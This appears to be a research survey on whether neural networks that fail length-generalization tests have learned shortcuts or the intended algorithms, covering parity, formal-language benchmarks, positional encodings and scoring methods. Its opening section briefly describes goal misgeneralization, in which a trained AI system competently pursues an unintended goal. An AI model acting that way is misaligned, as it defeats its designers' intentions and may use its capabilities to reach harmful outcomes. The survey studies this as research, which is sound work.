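# Length generalization failures as evidence on whether networks learn intended algorithms or shortcuts

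## What a length test is meant to show

Training a neural network adjusts its weights, the many numbers its behaviour depends on, until its outputs match the right answers on a set of examples. Nobody writes down the procedure the network follows, and a perfect score does not reveal it, because very different procedures can give the same answers on any finite set of examples. To find out which procedure a network has learned, researchers often use small tasks with an exact rule, such as adding two numbers, checking that brackets close in the right order, or reversing a string. A few lines of ordinary code can solve these tasks for inputs of any size. Researchers can therefore train a network on short inputs, test it on long ones, and infer from the results what it learned.

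Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in the training data. Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023), in *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, give the example of training on 10-digit additions and testing on 20-digit ones, and they treat the outcome as an indication of whether the model has learned the correct algorithm. Similarly, a pupil who can add three-digit numbers but not four-digit ones has probably not learned to carry, since carrying works the same way in every column. An intended algorithm is a procedure that computes the task's true function at every input length. A shortcut is a learned solution that agrees with the true function on the training inputs but departs from it elsewhere. The usual inference from failure on long inputs to a shortcut is less secure than it looks.

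AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, faces a version of the same problem. In goal misgeneralization, a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues an unintended goal, despite correct feedback in training. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this with capability failure, in which the system loses its competence and pursues nothing coherent. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) says that goal misgeneralization may be more dangerous, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states.

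Shah and colleagues see both failures as cases of underspecification, in which two settings of the weights do equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Which solution emerges depends partly on inductive bias, meaning whatever in the architecture, optimizer or data makes training favour one fitting solution over another. It also depends partly on chance, which experimenters control through the seed, the number that fixes a run's random initial weights, data order, or both. For a task like addition, the right answer is at least clear.

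### Recurrent networks and transformers

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a hidden state, a list of numbers that is its only record of the earlier symbols. At every step, whether the fifth or the five-thousandth, the same learned function combines that state with the next symbol to produce a new state. *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models* (Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues, 2026) points out that the network therefore has to work each symbol into its state when the symbol arrives, since it cannot go back and recompute from the whole input later.

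A transformer, the design behind today's language models, processes all positions in parallel through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, scores the other positions for each position (in most language models only the earlier ones), converts the scores into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted average of the information at those positions. The second, a small feedforward network, transforms each position separately. Attention largely ignores order, so designers add a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each symbol is in the input. The number of layers does not grow with the input, which may run to thousands of symbols while the stack has as few as six layers. Even so, nothing rules out length generalization in advance. Attention can average over any number of positions, and Zhou and colleagues observe that, positional encodings aside,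 one fixed set of weights already defines a function on sequences of every length.

### Parity by flipping and by counting

The parity task is to decide whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. One way to solve it uses a single bit of memory, which starts at 0, flips at every 1 in the string, and stays the same at every 0. The number of 1s is odd if the memory ends at 1. On the string 01101, the memory after each symbol is 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, so the answer is "odd". Each step is one of four cases, because the memory holds 0 or 1 and the next symbol is 0 or 1. All four cases occur in strings of two bits, so a longer string adds more steps but no new kind of step.

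The other way, which suits a transformer, is to count all the 1s at once and then look up whether the count is odd. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single layer can do this, with attention computing the sum and the feedforward part computing the remainder on division by two. Liu and colleagues add that, without a built-in periodic function, the feedforward part has to memorize the answer for each count, like a table that lists 17 as odd and 18 as even.

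The number of 1s in a random string of length *n* averages *n*/2, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. If the network trains on random strings of length 40, the average is 20 and the standard deviation 3.2, so about 99.9% of the strings contain between 10 and 30. At length 200, the average is 100 and the standard deviation 7.1. A table learned on the short strings cannot have an entry above 40, and a random 200-bit string has 40 or fewer 1s less than once in 10^17 draws, so the table has no entry for practically every long string. The network also cannot extend the table by continuing a trend, because the right answer reverses with each additional 1. Unless its outputs happen to keep alternating, it will be right about half the time, which is chance level.

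The flipping procedure and the table are indistinguishable on the training strings. A 200-bit string is a distinguishing input: an input on which two solutions that agree in training give different answers. But so is a 40-bit string with thirty-eight 1s, if training never included one, and at odds of about seven in ten billion it very likely did not. Length is a convenient way of reaching counts that training left out. (Transformers do show signs of counting on parity, as both Liu and colleagues and Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, report.)

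### Two meanings of "shortcut"

The literature uses the word "shortcut" for two different things, and parity by counting can be either. Liu and colleagues use it for a network that computes a step-by-step process in far fewer layers than the process has steps. They study finite automata, which are machines with a fixed number of states that read a string one symbol at a time. The flipping procedure is a finite automaton with two states. They prove that, for every finite automaton, a transformer can reproduce *T* steps with a number of layers that grows only as the logarithm of *T*. Such a solution may be exactly correct, and this report calls it a parallel shortcut. The definition allows a different network for each *T*, so a parallel shortcut that is exact at length 100 is not guaranteed to be right at length 200 with the same weights.

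In the other sense, given at the start, a shortcut is a solution that is right in training and wrong elsewhere. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) defines it more narrowly, as a rule that fits the training domain and is also simpler than the true one. The paper's example is recognizing strings made of a block of 0s followed by an equally long block of 1s. If the training set contains only two such strings, listing them can take less code than stating the general rule, but the list rejects every longer string of this form. Simplicity is a plausible reason for training to arrive at such a rule, but it need not be part of the definition, since a complicated rule that breaks at length 41 is just as wrong.

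A network that counts and then applies a true odd-or-even function is using a parallel shortcut, which is also an intended algorithm because it is right for every count. If the network instead looks up the count in a table that stops at 40, it is using a shortcut in the bad sense, even though the attention part can be identical. Liu and colleagues connect the two senses by noting that "partially-learned computational shortcuts can be statistical shortcuts."

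### Three explanations of a failure

Suppose a network is perfect at length 40 and no better than chance at length 200. It may have learned another function, as in the case of the table. Ebrahimi and colleagues found a sign of this that doesn't require testing on long inputs. On addition modulo 5 (add up a list of numbers and keep the remainder on division by five), they measured how many examples a network needs to learn all lengths up to a maximum together, and compared this with the total for separate networks that each learn one length. If a single procedure serves every length, learning them together should take far fewer examples. Recurrent networks did need far fewer, provided the training format suited them. Transformers needed at least as many, and when they had to write out the running totals before answering, learning the lengths together took more than three times as many examples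 as learning them separately. Networks that needed fewer examples to learn the lengths together also tended to succeed on longer inputs. The evidence is correlational, but it is consistent with these transformers learning something like a separate solution for each length, which would leave them with nothing to apply at the next one.

Alternatively, the network may have learned the right procedure but execute it less precisely as inputs grow. Attention is inherently prone to this. If the highest and lowest scores in an attention step differ by at most δ, none of the *n* positions can receive a weight above *e*^δ/*n* (at the standard setting of softmax, the formula that turns scores into weights). Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, use this bound to prove that attention must eventually spread out as inputs grow, however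 sharp it was on the training sizes. They measured an average δ of about 5.7 in Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on an input of some 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). With that spread and input length, no token can receive more than about 7% of the weight in an attention step.

Mohsenvand (2026) documents such a failure in *Attention at Absolute Zero*. He trained networks to pick the highest-priority item from sets of at most 16 items. On sets of 4,096, one of the networks was right 42% of the time. When he kept the same weights but replaced the soft weighted average with an exact reading of the best-scoring candidates, accuracy was at least 99.96% at every size and on every seed. The network had learned to compare items correctly, but the averaging had blurred the comparisons.

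Recurrent networks can also lose precision as small errors in the hidden state add up from step to step. In a large family of modern designs, the new state is a linear function of the old one plus a term for the input. Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) prove in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics* that if such a network preserves its states exactly, it cannot shrink errors in the directions that distinguish those states. On parity, the hidden states for "odd" and "even" drift until the readout can no longer distinguish them. An older design with a nonlinear update can correct this drift. After training on sequences up to length 60, it still passed at length 1,000 on parity and two harder tasks.

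In *The Automaton Underneath*, Howe (2026) trained linear recurrent networks on parity at length 32 and found them at chance by position 512. In these networks each symbol both reflects the hidden state and adds something to it. When Howe switched off the addition in the finished networks, without retraining, accuracy at position 512 rose to 1.00 on all five seeds. The networks therefore had the right procedure even though they failed the length test. But the repair is fragile. It worked on only one or two seeds in five in models with more reflections per symbol than parity needs, and on two when the task was finding remainders after division by three.

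Finally, the architecture or the positional encoding may be unable to handle the new lengths. The clearest example is an encoding that learns a separate vector for each position. If no training string is longer than 16, training never uses or adjusts the vector for position 30. Singh, Mishra and Raut (2026), in *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize*, trained a one-layer transformer to copy the symbol a fixed number of places back. With learned position vectors, accuracy was 1.00 within the training lengths and about 0.07 beyond them, where guessing gives 0.05. With rotary encoding, under which positions affect an attention score only through the distance between them, accuracy fell from 1.00 at length 12 to 0.83 at length 48. Singh and colleagues attribute this slow decline to the spreading of attention.

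One remedy for unfamiliar positions is to draw position labels during training from a range wider than any test will need, while keeping their order. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) reports significant gains from this method. But unfamiliar positions are seldom the only cause of failure. On parity, both Anil and colleagues and Liu and colleagues found that making the positions familiar reduced failures but did not eliminate them.

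These explanations overlap. The weights fix an output for every input, so a network that fails at length 200 is, strictly speaking, computing a different function from the intended one, whatever the cause. In practice, the explanations differ in what would repair the failure, which could be different training, sharper execution of the same weights, or position signals that training has covered. Some cases are hard to classify even by this standard. Mohsenvand also trained ordinary attention networks on the highest-priority task, and their scores carried a small fixed bias for each class of item, a few thousandths of the priority range. Two priorities are rarely that close among 16 items but often are among 4,096, where an exact reading of the same weights was right only 36.3% of the time. One could call that the right procedure with a slight miscalibration, or a wrong procedure that 16 items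 cannot expose, and the length test does not settle which. The test also settles little if the cause is an untrained position vector, because the failure is then no evidence about which rule training favoured.

### Why a pass is not proof

Even success on a length test is ambiguous, because a test at length 200 doesn't show what happens at length 2,000. In the experiments of Chung and colleagues, a one-layer version of Mamba-3, a modern recurrent design, learned parity up to length 60 and kept at least 90% accuracy up to length 200, but not at 300. An experimenter who stopped at 200 would have reported a success. The language models in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) were perfect up to a length close to that of their training data, then dropped steeply at a cutoff that varied with the mechanism they had learned. Short inputs can also expose a failure. One recurrent network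 in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2017) scored 100% on both its training and test sets, but accepted the five-letter word "acall", which was not in the set of strings it was meant to recognize.

Zhou and colleagues do not expect any trained transformer to perform perfectly at arbitrary lengths, because optimization is noisy and numerical precision is finite. An eventual decline in performance therefore does not by itself show that the learned procedure was wrong from the start.

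He and Wu (2026) make the underlying difficulty precise in *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound*, connecting it to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Kripke imagined an operation "quus" that agrees with "plus" when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5, so sums of smaller numbers can't distinguish the two. He and Wu prove that any learner whose decisions depend on a quantity that grows with the input, such as a position or a count, has a counterpart that acts identically on everything in training but answers differently on some longer input. Raising the test length only means that the counterpart first differs at a greater length. The result applies to the counting procedure for parity because its decisions depend on a count.

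The flipping procedure reads only the current symbol and one bit of memory, and for learners restricted in that way the result is the reverse. There is a finite size such that any of these learners that is correct on inputs up to that size is also correct on every longer input its memory can hold. This size grows with the number of internal states, because a learner with spare states can count through the short inputs and change its answers afterwards. Passing a length test can therefore establish that a network learned the intended algorithm, but only if we also know what the network reads when it decides, which accuracy figures don't show. He and Wu propose a check that uses only short inputs. It shifts every position, or the count of steps, by the same amount and tests whether the answers change. If they do, the learner depends on a quantity that will go beyond the range seen in training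 when inputs are longer.

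## Training on short inputs and testing on long ones

Length tests predate transformers. In the 1990s several groups trained small recurrent networks on counting languages, such as the one whose strings are a block of a's followed by an equally long block of b's. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues, 2022) reviews these studies. The networks learned simple counting languages, but when the strings had a third block of the same length, they generalized only to lengths close to those in training. Most studies tested one kind of network on a few tasks, and conditions varied between studies, so the results were hard to compare.

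### Fifteen tasks under one protocol

Delétang and colleagues used the same protocol to train 20,910 networks on 15 tasks from different levels of the Chomsky hierarchy. The hierarchy sorts formal languages (sets of strings with an exact rule for membership) by the memory a machine needs to recognize them. A regular language needs only a finite automaton. A context-free language, such as brackets nested to any depth, also requires a stack, a memory that gives access only to the item added last. A context-sensitive language, such as all strings that consist of the same word twice, requires a tape on which the machine can move back and forth.

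The networks had to produce an answer, such as the input in reverse, by filling in blank symbols after the input. Training used random strings of 1 to 40 symbols, and testing used strings of 41 to 500. The score is the share of answer symbols that are right, averaged over the test lengths. Delétang and colleagues reported the best score over 10 seeds and several training settings, and counted 90% as success. They compared a plain recurrent network, an LSTM (a recurrent network with memory cells that can serve as counters), recurrent networks with an added stack or tape, and transformers, for which they kept the best of five options for the positional encoding. These are some of the scores, in percent:

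| Task | Level | Plain recurrent | LSTM | With stack | With tape | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even pairs (do the first and last symbols match?) | regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 96.4 |
| Parity | regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 52.0 |
| Cycle navigation (where do steps around a ring of five places end?) | regular | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 61.9 |
| Reversal | context-free | 62.0 | 60.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 62.3 |
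| Bracketed arithmetic, modulo 5 | context-free | 41.3 | 59.2 | 96.1 | 95.4 | 32.5 |
| Duplication | context-sensitive | 50.3 | 57.6 | 52.8 | 100.0 | 52.8 |
| Binary addition | context-sensitive | 50.3 | 55.5 | 52.7 | 100.0 | 54.3 |
| Sorting | context-sensitive | 27.9 | 99.3 | 78.1 | 70.7 | 91.9 |

Guessing gives 20% on cycle navigation, arithmetic and sorting, and 50% on the rest.

For recurrent networks, the type of memory predicts most of the pattern. The plain network succeeded on all four regular tasks and on nothing else. A stack added three of the four context-free tasks, and a tape added four context-sensitive ones. Transformers do not fit the hierarchy. They passed only even pairs and sorting, and failed on parity, which needs one bit of memory. (Zhou and colleagues conjecture instead that transformers generalize when a short program in RASP, a language whose operations mirror transformer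 layers, solves the task at every length.)

Delétang and colleagues treat success at these lengths as strong evidence that a network has learned the correct algorithm. They are more cautious about what failure shows, since weights that solve the task may exist even if training did not find them. Because they reported the best run, a high score shows that training can find a solution, but not that it usually does.

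### Accepting and rejecting strings

The Chomsky hierarchy classifies machines that accept or reject strings, so experiments in which networks write out answers test only an analogue of it. Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024), in *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, therefore trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs and transformers to accept or reject strings from 18 languages. Each training set had 10,000 strings of up to 40 symbols, and the test strings had up to 500. About half the strings belonged to the language, and the rest were either random strings or valid strings with a few random edits. The edited strings matter because a random string often looks so unlike a valid one that a network can reject it without having learned the rule.

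Butoi and colleagues also varied the validation set, the held-out examples used to decide when to stop training and which version of the network to keep. When validation strings have up to 40 symbols, only inductive bias determines how a network handles longer ones. When they have up to 80, longer strings influence the selection, although the network never trains on them. On parity, transformers averaged 56% accuracy in the first setting and LSTMs 90%. In the second, the best of 40 transformers reached 60% and the best LSTM 100%. Keeping the wrong version therefore does not fully explain the transformers' failure on parity.

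Some other results also changed with the form of the task. On even pairs, transformers now averaged 99%, LSTMs 83% and plain recurrent networks 60%, although recurrent networks had excelled in the earlier experiments. On cycle navigation, no network exceeded 93%, and all three kinds tended to accept strings that had the right format but ended in the wrong digit. How architectures rank on length tests therefore depends partly on whether the network has to give an answer or check one.

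### The 2026 rerun

He and Wu reran the 15 tasks and scored fit and extrapolation separately. A run "fits" if it is at least 99% correct on new strings of 31 to 40 symbols, and it "extrapolates" if it averages at least 99% on lengths 41 to 500. They trained three seeds per task for each kind of network, including a machine they designed.

| Network | Runs | Fit | Fit and extrapolate |
|---|---|---|---|
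| He and Wu's clock machine | 45 | 30 | 27 |
| LSTM | 45 | 19 | 12 |
| Transformer, rotary encoding | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Transformer, no encoding | 45 | 2 | 0 |

Most of the transformers never mastered the training lengths, so their scores on long inputs are not evidence about whether they learned shortcuts. On parity, for example, none of the six transformer runs fit the training data. Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, also found that transformers failed to fit their training data on parity, and they suspect the cause is difficulty in optimization rather than a limit on what the architecture can compute. Reversal is a clearer case of length failure. All three rotary transformers fit the training data, yet a transformer that reversed strings of 40 symbols without error was at chance by length 50.

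The clock machine has a recurrent network, called the controller, and a memory. At every step the controller writes a record, and the memory files it under the current readings of three clocks. Each clock is a set of five rings with 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 positions that turn together, so it has 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 2,310 readings. The controller can move a clock by up to two steps in either direction or reset it to zero, but it never receives the readings themselves. It receives only the latest record filed under a clock's current reading, or under a reading at a small fixed offset from it. If there is no such record, it receives a signal saying so. To reverse a string, a trained controller moves a clock forward once for each input symbol, then back once for each answer symbol. At each step back, the lookup returns the symbol to write. Longer inputs only require more of the same steps, as with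 the flipping procedure for parity.

All three reversal machines extrapolated to longer strings after training on strings of at most five symbols. He and Wu then replaced the rings with larger ones, without retraining, and the machines reversed a string of a million symbols without error.

The 27 successes out of 30 are not a success rate for ordinary networks, because He and Wu built the memory by hand from their theory and allowed the machine up to six training attempts per run, against three for the LSTMs and transformers. The machine solved nine tasks, including five that no LSTM or transformer solved, but the tape network of Delétang and colleagues had already solved those five. Comparing versions of the machine is more informative. In one version the clocks kept their soft training form, so a lookup blended records from nearby readings instead of returning an exact match. All 15 runs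 of this version fit the training lengths. At length 500, accuracy on the four tasks that require the memory was between 48% and 71%, while accuracy on modular arithmetic, which does not require it, stayed at 99% or above. Both versions were adequate on short inputs, but they behaved very differently on long ones because they looked up the past differently.

### Positional encodings as a confound

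Delétang and colleagues suspected that unfamiliar positions caused many of their transformers' failures. In a transformer trained on reversal, first-layer activations looked similar for inputs of 40 and 50 symbols but completely different for inputs of 150.

Reversal and copying are especially vulnerable to failure on longer inputs. In the format of these experiments, the *k*-th answer symbol in a reversal comes 2*k* − 1 places after the symbol it repeats, so 40-symbol strings involve distances up to 79 and 50-symbol strings distances up to 99. In copying, the distance equals the length of the string, so each new length requires a new distance. *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention* (2026) summarizes the evidence as showing that relative encodings generalize to longer inputs when the required distance is fixed, absolute encodings do so when the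 required position is fixed, and nearly every scheme fails when the distance grows.

But new distances cannot fully explain the collapse in the rerun. When a network reverses 50 symbols, its first 40 answers need only distances that occur in training. If it failed only on the last 10, it would guess those and still score about 90% overall. A network that scores at chance must therefore be failing at familiar distances too.

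One possible remedy is to leave out the positional encoding. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) compared four encodings with none on ten tasks, including copying, addition and sorting. They trained transformers of about 107 million weights on lengths up to 20 for most tasks, and tested them on lengths up to 40. Models with no encoding ranked best overall. The relative encoding from the language model T5, which learns a bias for each distance and treats all large distances alike, came close behind. ALiBi, which lowers attention scores in proportion to distance, ranked in the middle, and rotary and sinusoidal encodings did poorly.

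Removing the positional encoding requires a transformer in which each position attends only to earlier ones. If every position attends to every other, as in the experiments of Delétang and colleagues and of He and Wu, a transformer without an encoding cannot distinguish different orders of the same symbols. This helps explain why so few of He and Wu's runs without an encoding fit. When attention runs only backwards, Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that the first layer can reconstruct position. For example, if attention spreads evenly over the *t* symbols so far, the start symbol receives a weight of 1/*t*. But that weight also takes new values on longer inputs, so the confound remains even without the encoding.

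Later rankings differ from the 2023 ranking. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines* (2026), ALiBi was the most robust, rotary encoding was near the bottom, and having no encoding was competitive on only one task. In *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers* (2026), sinusoidal encoding averaged 95.3% over 20 seeds on majority (deciding whether there are more 1s than 0s) and no encoding averaged 91.6%, with overlapping uncertainty intervals. *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes* (2026) treats omitting positional encodings as necessary for length generalization on algorithmic tasks. That is too strong, because the best of Butoi and colleagues' transformers, which used sinusoidal encoding, were 100% correct up to length 500 at checking whether a string begins with a 1. Altabaa and colleagues' conclusion that different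 tasks need different encodings fits the evidence better.

Researchers have found two ways to separate failures caused by unfamiliar positions from failures to learn the task. One, used in *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers*, is to train with randomized position labels, which ranged from 1 to 2,048. He and Wu list the best transformer scores from that work, which used the same 15 tasks. The best score on reversal was 95.1%, compared with the 62.3% that Delétang and colleagues had obtained. The best scores on duplication, binary addition and parity were 75.1%, 64.5% and 52.6%. Unfamiliar positions thus account for much of the failure on reversal and almost none of it on parity. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, report gains from a similar method that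 draws continuous position values.

In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) trained transformers to copy ten symbols after a delay of 15 to 25 places, in sequences of 256 symbols. They then tested other delays at the same sequence length, so the test contained no new positions. Within the trained range, the networks did well whichever positional encoding they used. Outside it, the results depended strongly on the encoding. Networks with rotary encoding did worst, and those without any positional encoding did best. A network can therefore fail to extend a rule to new distances even when it has seen every position.

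Longer inputs can also require outputs that never appeared in training. Du, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Short Alignment for Effective Long-Context Modeling in LLMs*, trained transformers on strings of up to 10 bits and tested them on strings of up to 50. Without a positional encoding, networks that predicted the mean of the bits generalized well. Networks that predicted the length of the string failed with every encoding. The mean always lies between 0 and 1, but predicting the length of a longer string requires a number above 10, which the network never had to output in training. When Du and colleagues trained the network to predict one divided by the square root of the length, and converted the result back to a length, its predictions were nearly perfect up to length 35. Most of the 15 tasks avoid this problem because their answers use a fixed set of symbols.

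### Right symbols and right answers

Delétang and colleagues gave credit for every correct symbol, while Kazemnejad and colleagues counted an answer as right only if all of it matched. The same network can score very differently on these two measures. Suppose a network reverses strings by getting the first 40 answer symbols right and guessing the rest. Its accuracy per symbol would be 70% at length 100 and 54% at length 500, and would average 60.9% over lengths 41 to 500. Its exact-match score would be practically zero at most of these lengths. In the table above, the LSTM scored 60.9% on reversal, and the plain recurrent network and the transformer scored about 62%. Those networks may have done something like this, or something else that produces a similar average. An exact-match score could not distinguish this network from one that guesses every symbol, because both would score near zero.

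A model can also score moderately well on average with a rule that is wrong nearly everywhere. He and Wu trained clock machines on binary additions of up to 10 symbols, and these machines scored 72% to 83% per symbol on lengths 41 to 500. On 256 sums of two 100-bit numbers, they got none right. They were wrong on 4% to 11% of the four lowest bits and on 37% to 49% of the bits beyond the twentieth, so they had learned something that resembles addition only in the lowest bits.

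When scores are high, per-symbol accuracy and the share of answers entirely right can rank networks differently. One machine trained on up to 40 symbols averaged 98.9% per symbol but got only 70.7% of the 100-bit sums entirely right. Machines trained on up to 20 symbols averaged between 97.5% and 99.1% per symbol, yet got at least 99.2% of those sums right. The comparison is rough because the averages come from other sums of many lengths. A machine that made errors at random on 1.1% of symbols would get about a third of these 102-symbol answers right. The first machine did better because its errors were concentrated at the highest bits and the end mark.

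Exact match comes closer to measuring whether the network gets the task right, but it penalizes length itself. A network that is right on 99.9% of symbols at every length will complete a 500-symbol answer without error only 61% of the time. Its exact-match accuracy falls steadily with length even though its procedure works as well at length 500 as at length 40. In *Parallelizable Neural Turing Machines*, many runs dropped to zero exact-match accuracy between lengths 70 and 120, but exact match alone doesn't show whether they got one symbol wrong or all of them. Plotting per-symbol accuracy by length and position in the answer would show the difference.

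Tests that ask a network to accept or reject strings have a similar problem. On binary addition, the best recurrent networks of Butoi and colleagues reached 92%, and their only mistakes were on strings with the right format and a wrong sum. A network that checked only the format, without adding anything, would score above 75%. It would accept all the valid strings, which are half the test, and reject nearly all the random strings, which are another quarter, along with any edited strings whose format was broken. The 92% may therefore overstate how well the networks learned to add.

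### Different procedures with the same answers

Even perfect scores at every length would not be enough to determine which procedure a network uses. In the missing-duplicate task, the input is a binary string written twice with one symbol hidden, and the network has to supply that symbol. The obvious method is to copy the symbol from the same position in the other half, which requires remembering the string. But a string written twice always contains an even number of 1s, so the hidden symbol is 1 if the number of visible 1s is odd and 0 if it is even. Tracking whether that number is odd or even takes only one bit of memory. Both methods are correct at every length, so both count as intended algorithms, and no length test can distinguish them.

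He and Wu think that LSTMs and transformers solve the missing-duplicate task by computing parity. This is plausible for LSTMs, which learn parity easily, but doubtful for transformers, because the best ones with randomized positions scored 100% on missing duplicate and only 52.6% on parity. Transformers more likely compare the two halves of the input. Performance on a second task can therefore make one explanation more probable than another, although networks trained separately on two tasks may use different methods.

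He and Wu ran a more direct check on their clock machines. The three machines trained on this task scored 100.0%, 98.6% and 99.9% on long inputs. He and Wu then disabled the memory, so that every lookup returned nothing, and retested them at the training lengths. One still scored 100%, and the other two fell to 46% and 54%, about chance.

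## Parity, finite automata and one-bit memory

He and Wu could disable their machine's memory because they had built it as a separate part. An ordinary transformer has no part marked as a counter or a table. Experimenters can instead guess which shortcut a network uses, work out which inputs would make that shortcut fail, and test the network on them. If those inputs are no longer than the training strings, unfamiliar positions can't explain a failure. Liu and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in a 2022 study of how transformers track an automaton's state.

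### Simulating an automaton in a few layers

To simulate an automaton, a network has to output the automaton's state after every symbol. A network with as many layers as the string has symbols could update the state once per layer, but a shallower network has to combine several updates in one layer.

Suppose five people occupy five rooms, and the input is a list of events in which two of them swap rooms. The task is to report which of the 120 possible arrangements holds after each event. A network can apply the events one at a time, or it can combine neighbouring events first. If Ann and Bo swap, and then Bo and Cy swap, the result is a single rearrangement of three people, whichever rooms they started in. One layer can merge events like this, and each later layer can merge the results in pairs, doubling the number of events covered, so seven rounds cover 128 events. The method works for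 every finite automaton because steps can be grouped in any way as long as their order is kept, so a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input length is always enough. A network that has learned only seven rounds cannot combine all the events in a list of 200 this way, because that takes an eighth round.

For many automata, a transformer's depth need not grow with the length of the string. Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite automaton can be broken down into a cascade of simple units. In solvable automata, each unit is either a counter that tracks a remainder modulo a prime or a memory unit that holds a value until a new one overwrites it. Parity is the smallest such counter, and a single rewritable bit is the simplest such memory. Liu and colleagues show that one transformer layer can implement either kind of unit, so the depth depends on the automaton and not on the string's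 length. The width of their construction still grows with the length, because longer strings need a longer table of counts.

The five-room task is not solvable in this sense. Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer of fixed depth and polynomial width, whose numbers have about log *T* bits for an input of length *T*, cannot do such tasks at every length unless the complexity classes TC0 and NC1 are equal. TC0 contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve if a gate may take a majority vote over any number of inputs. NC1, which contains TC0, restricts each gate to a few inputs but lets the depth grow as the logarithm of the input size. The transformer can solve only problems in TC0, while tracking the five rooms is as hard as any problem in NC1.

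Theorists widely believe that TC0 and NC1 differ, but as *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) noted in January, nobody had proved it. AI systems then settled several famous questions in complexity theory during 2026, but apparently not this one. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), an October catalogue, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, and none of the titles indicates a separation of TC0 from NC1. The known methods for proving such limits work only up to ACC0, a class inside TC0, according to Allender, Pochuev and colleagues (2026) in *Topology inside NC^1*. In November, Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. But *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains that the proof gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes. The lower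 bound therefore remains conditional on TC0 ≠ NC1, which Lee (2026) still calls a conjecture in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, dated 18 November.

This matters less for length tests than one might expect. Parity is solvable, so a constant-depth solution exists whether or not the classes differ, yet transformers still have trouble with it. The bound also concerns all lengths at once, whereas at length 100 the five-room task needs only seven rounds of merging, which a network of moderate depth can perform.

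### Strings with too many 1s

Liu and colleagues trained transformers similar to GPT-2, with 1 to 16 layers, on 19 automata. Each run used at most a million random strings of 100 symbols, out of at least 2^100 possible strings, so no network could succeed by memorizing whole strings. For all 19 automata, including the five-room task, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings of the same kind, although the more complex automata needed deeper networks. Training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell partway through.

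Next, Liu and colleagues tested the transformers on parity strings with more or fewer 1s than the training strings, which contained 1s and 0s in equal proportion. Accuracy fell as the proportion of 1s moved further from one half. Liu and colleagues found that the errors occurred in strings whose number of 1s had been rare in training. For example, a random string of 100 bits has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing 80 or more 1s, so a million training strings would almost certainly include none. If each bit is instead a 1 with probability 0.8, the average string has 80.

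These results are the main behavioural evidence that transformers solve parity by counting 1s. The number of 1s should not affect the flipping procedure, because each of its four cases occurs in almost every training string. It should not affect merging in pairs either. Every stretch of a string either reverses the answer or leaves it alone, so a merge also has only four cases. A table of counts, however, should fail exactly at the counts it has no entry for. An LSTM stayed at 100% on the same strings, so they were not inherently harder. A transformer that wrote out the running state and whose attention favoured recent positions also stayed at 100%, so the architecture does not force a network to count when it can write down intermediate steps.

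The test does not rule out other explanations. A network could count 1s over shorter stretches and then combine the results, and it would also do worse on very lopsided strings. Liu and colleagues also found attention heads that spread their weight evenly, as counting requires, but they do not claim to have identified the procedure their networks use.

A parallel shortcut that relies on counting can also be a shortcut in the ordinary sense, because it can fail on counts that were rare or absent in training. Parity has only two states, and any reasonable training set covers both. But a network that computes parity by counting the ones must handle 101 possible counts at length 100, and training supplies only the common counts. Liu and colleagues suggest that rare counts may also explain some of the few errors that remained under training conditions.

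Accuracy dropped sharply just beyond the training lengths on both parity and nested brackets, but the LSTM and the transformer that wrote out its steps again stayed at 100%. Counts missing from training are enough to explain the parity result, but this test changes the positions as well as the counts. The test with lopsided strings is better evidence of counting because it changes only the counts.

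Another experiment hints at why recurrent networks did better. On the five-room task, Liu and colleagues hid some of the correct states during training. The LSTM remained accurate however many states were hidden, while transformers sometimes failed to find a good solution as more were hidden. A recurrent network applies the same update at every step, so a correct state shown anywhere in the string helps to fix that update.

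### Remembering one bit

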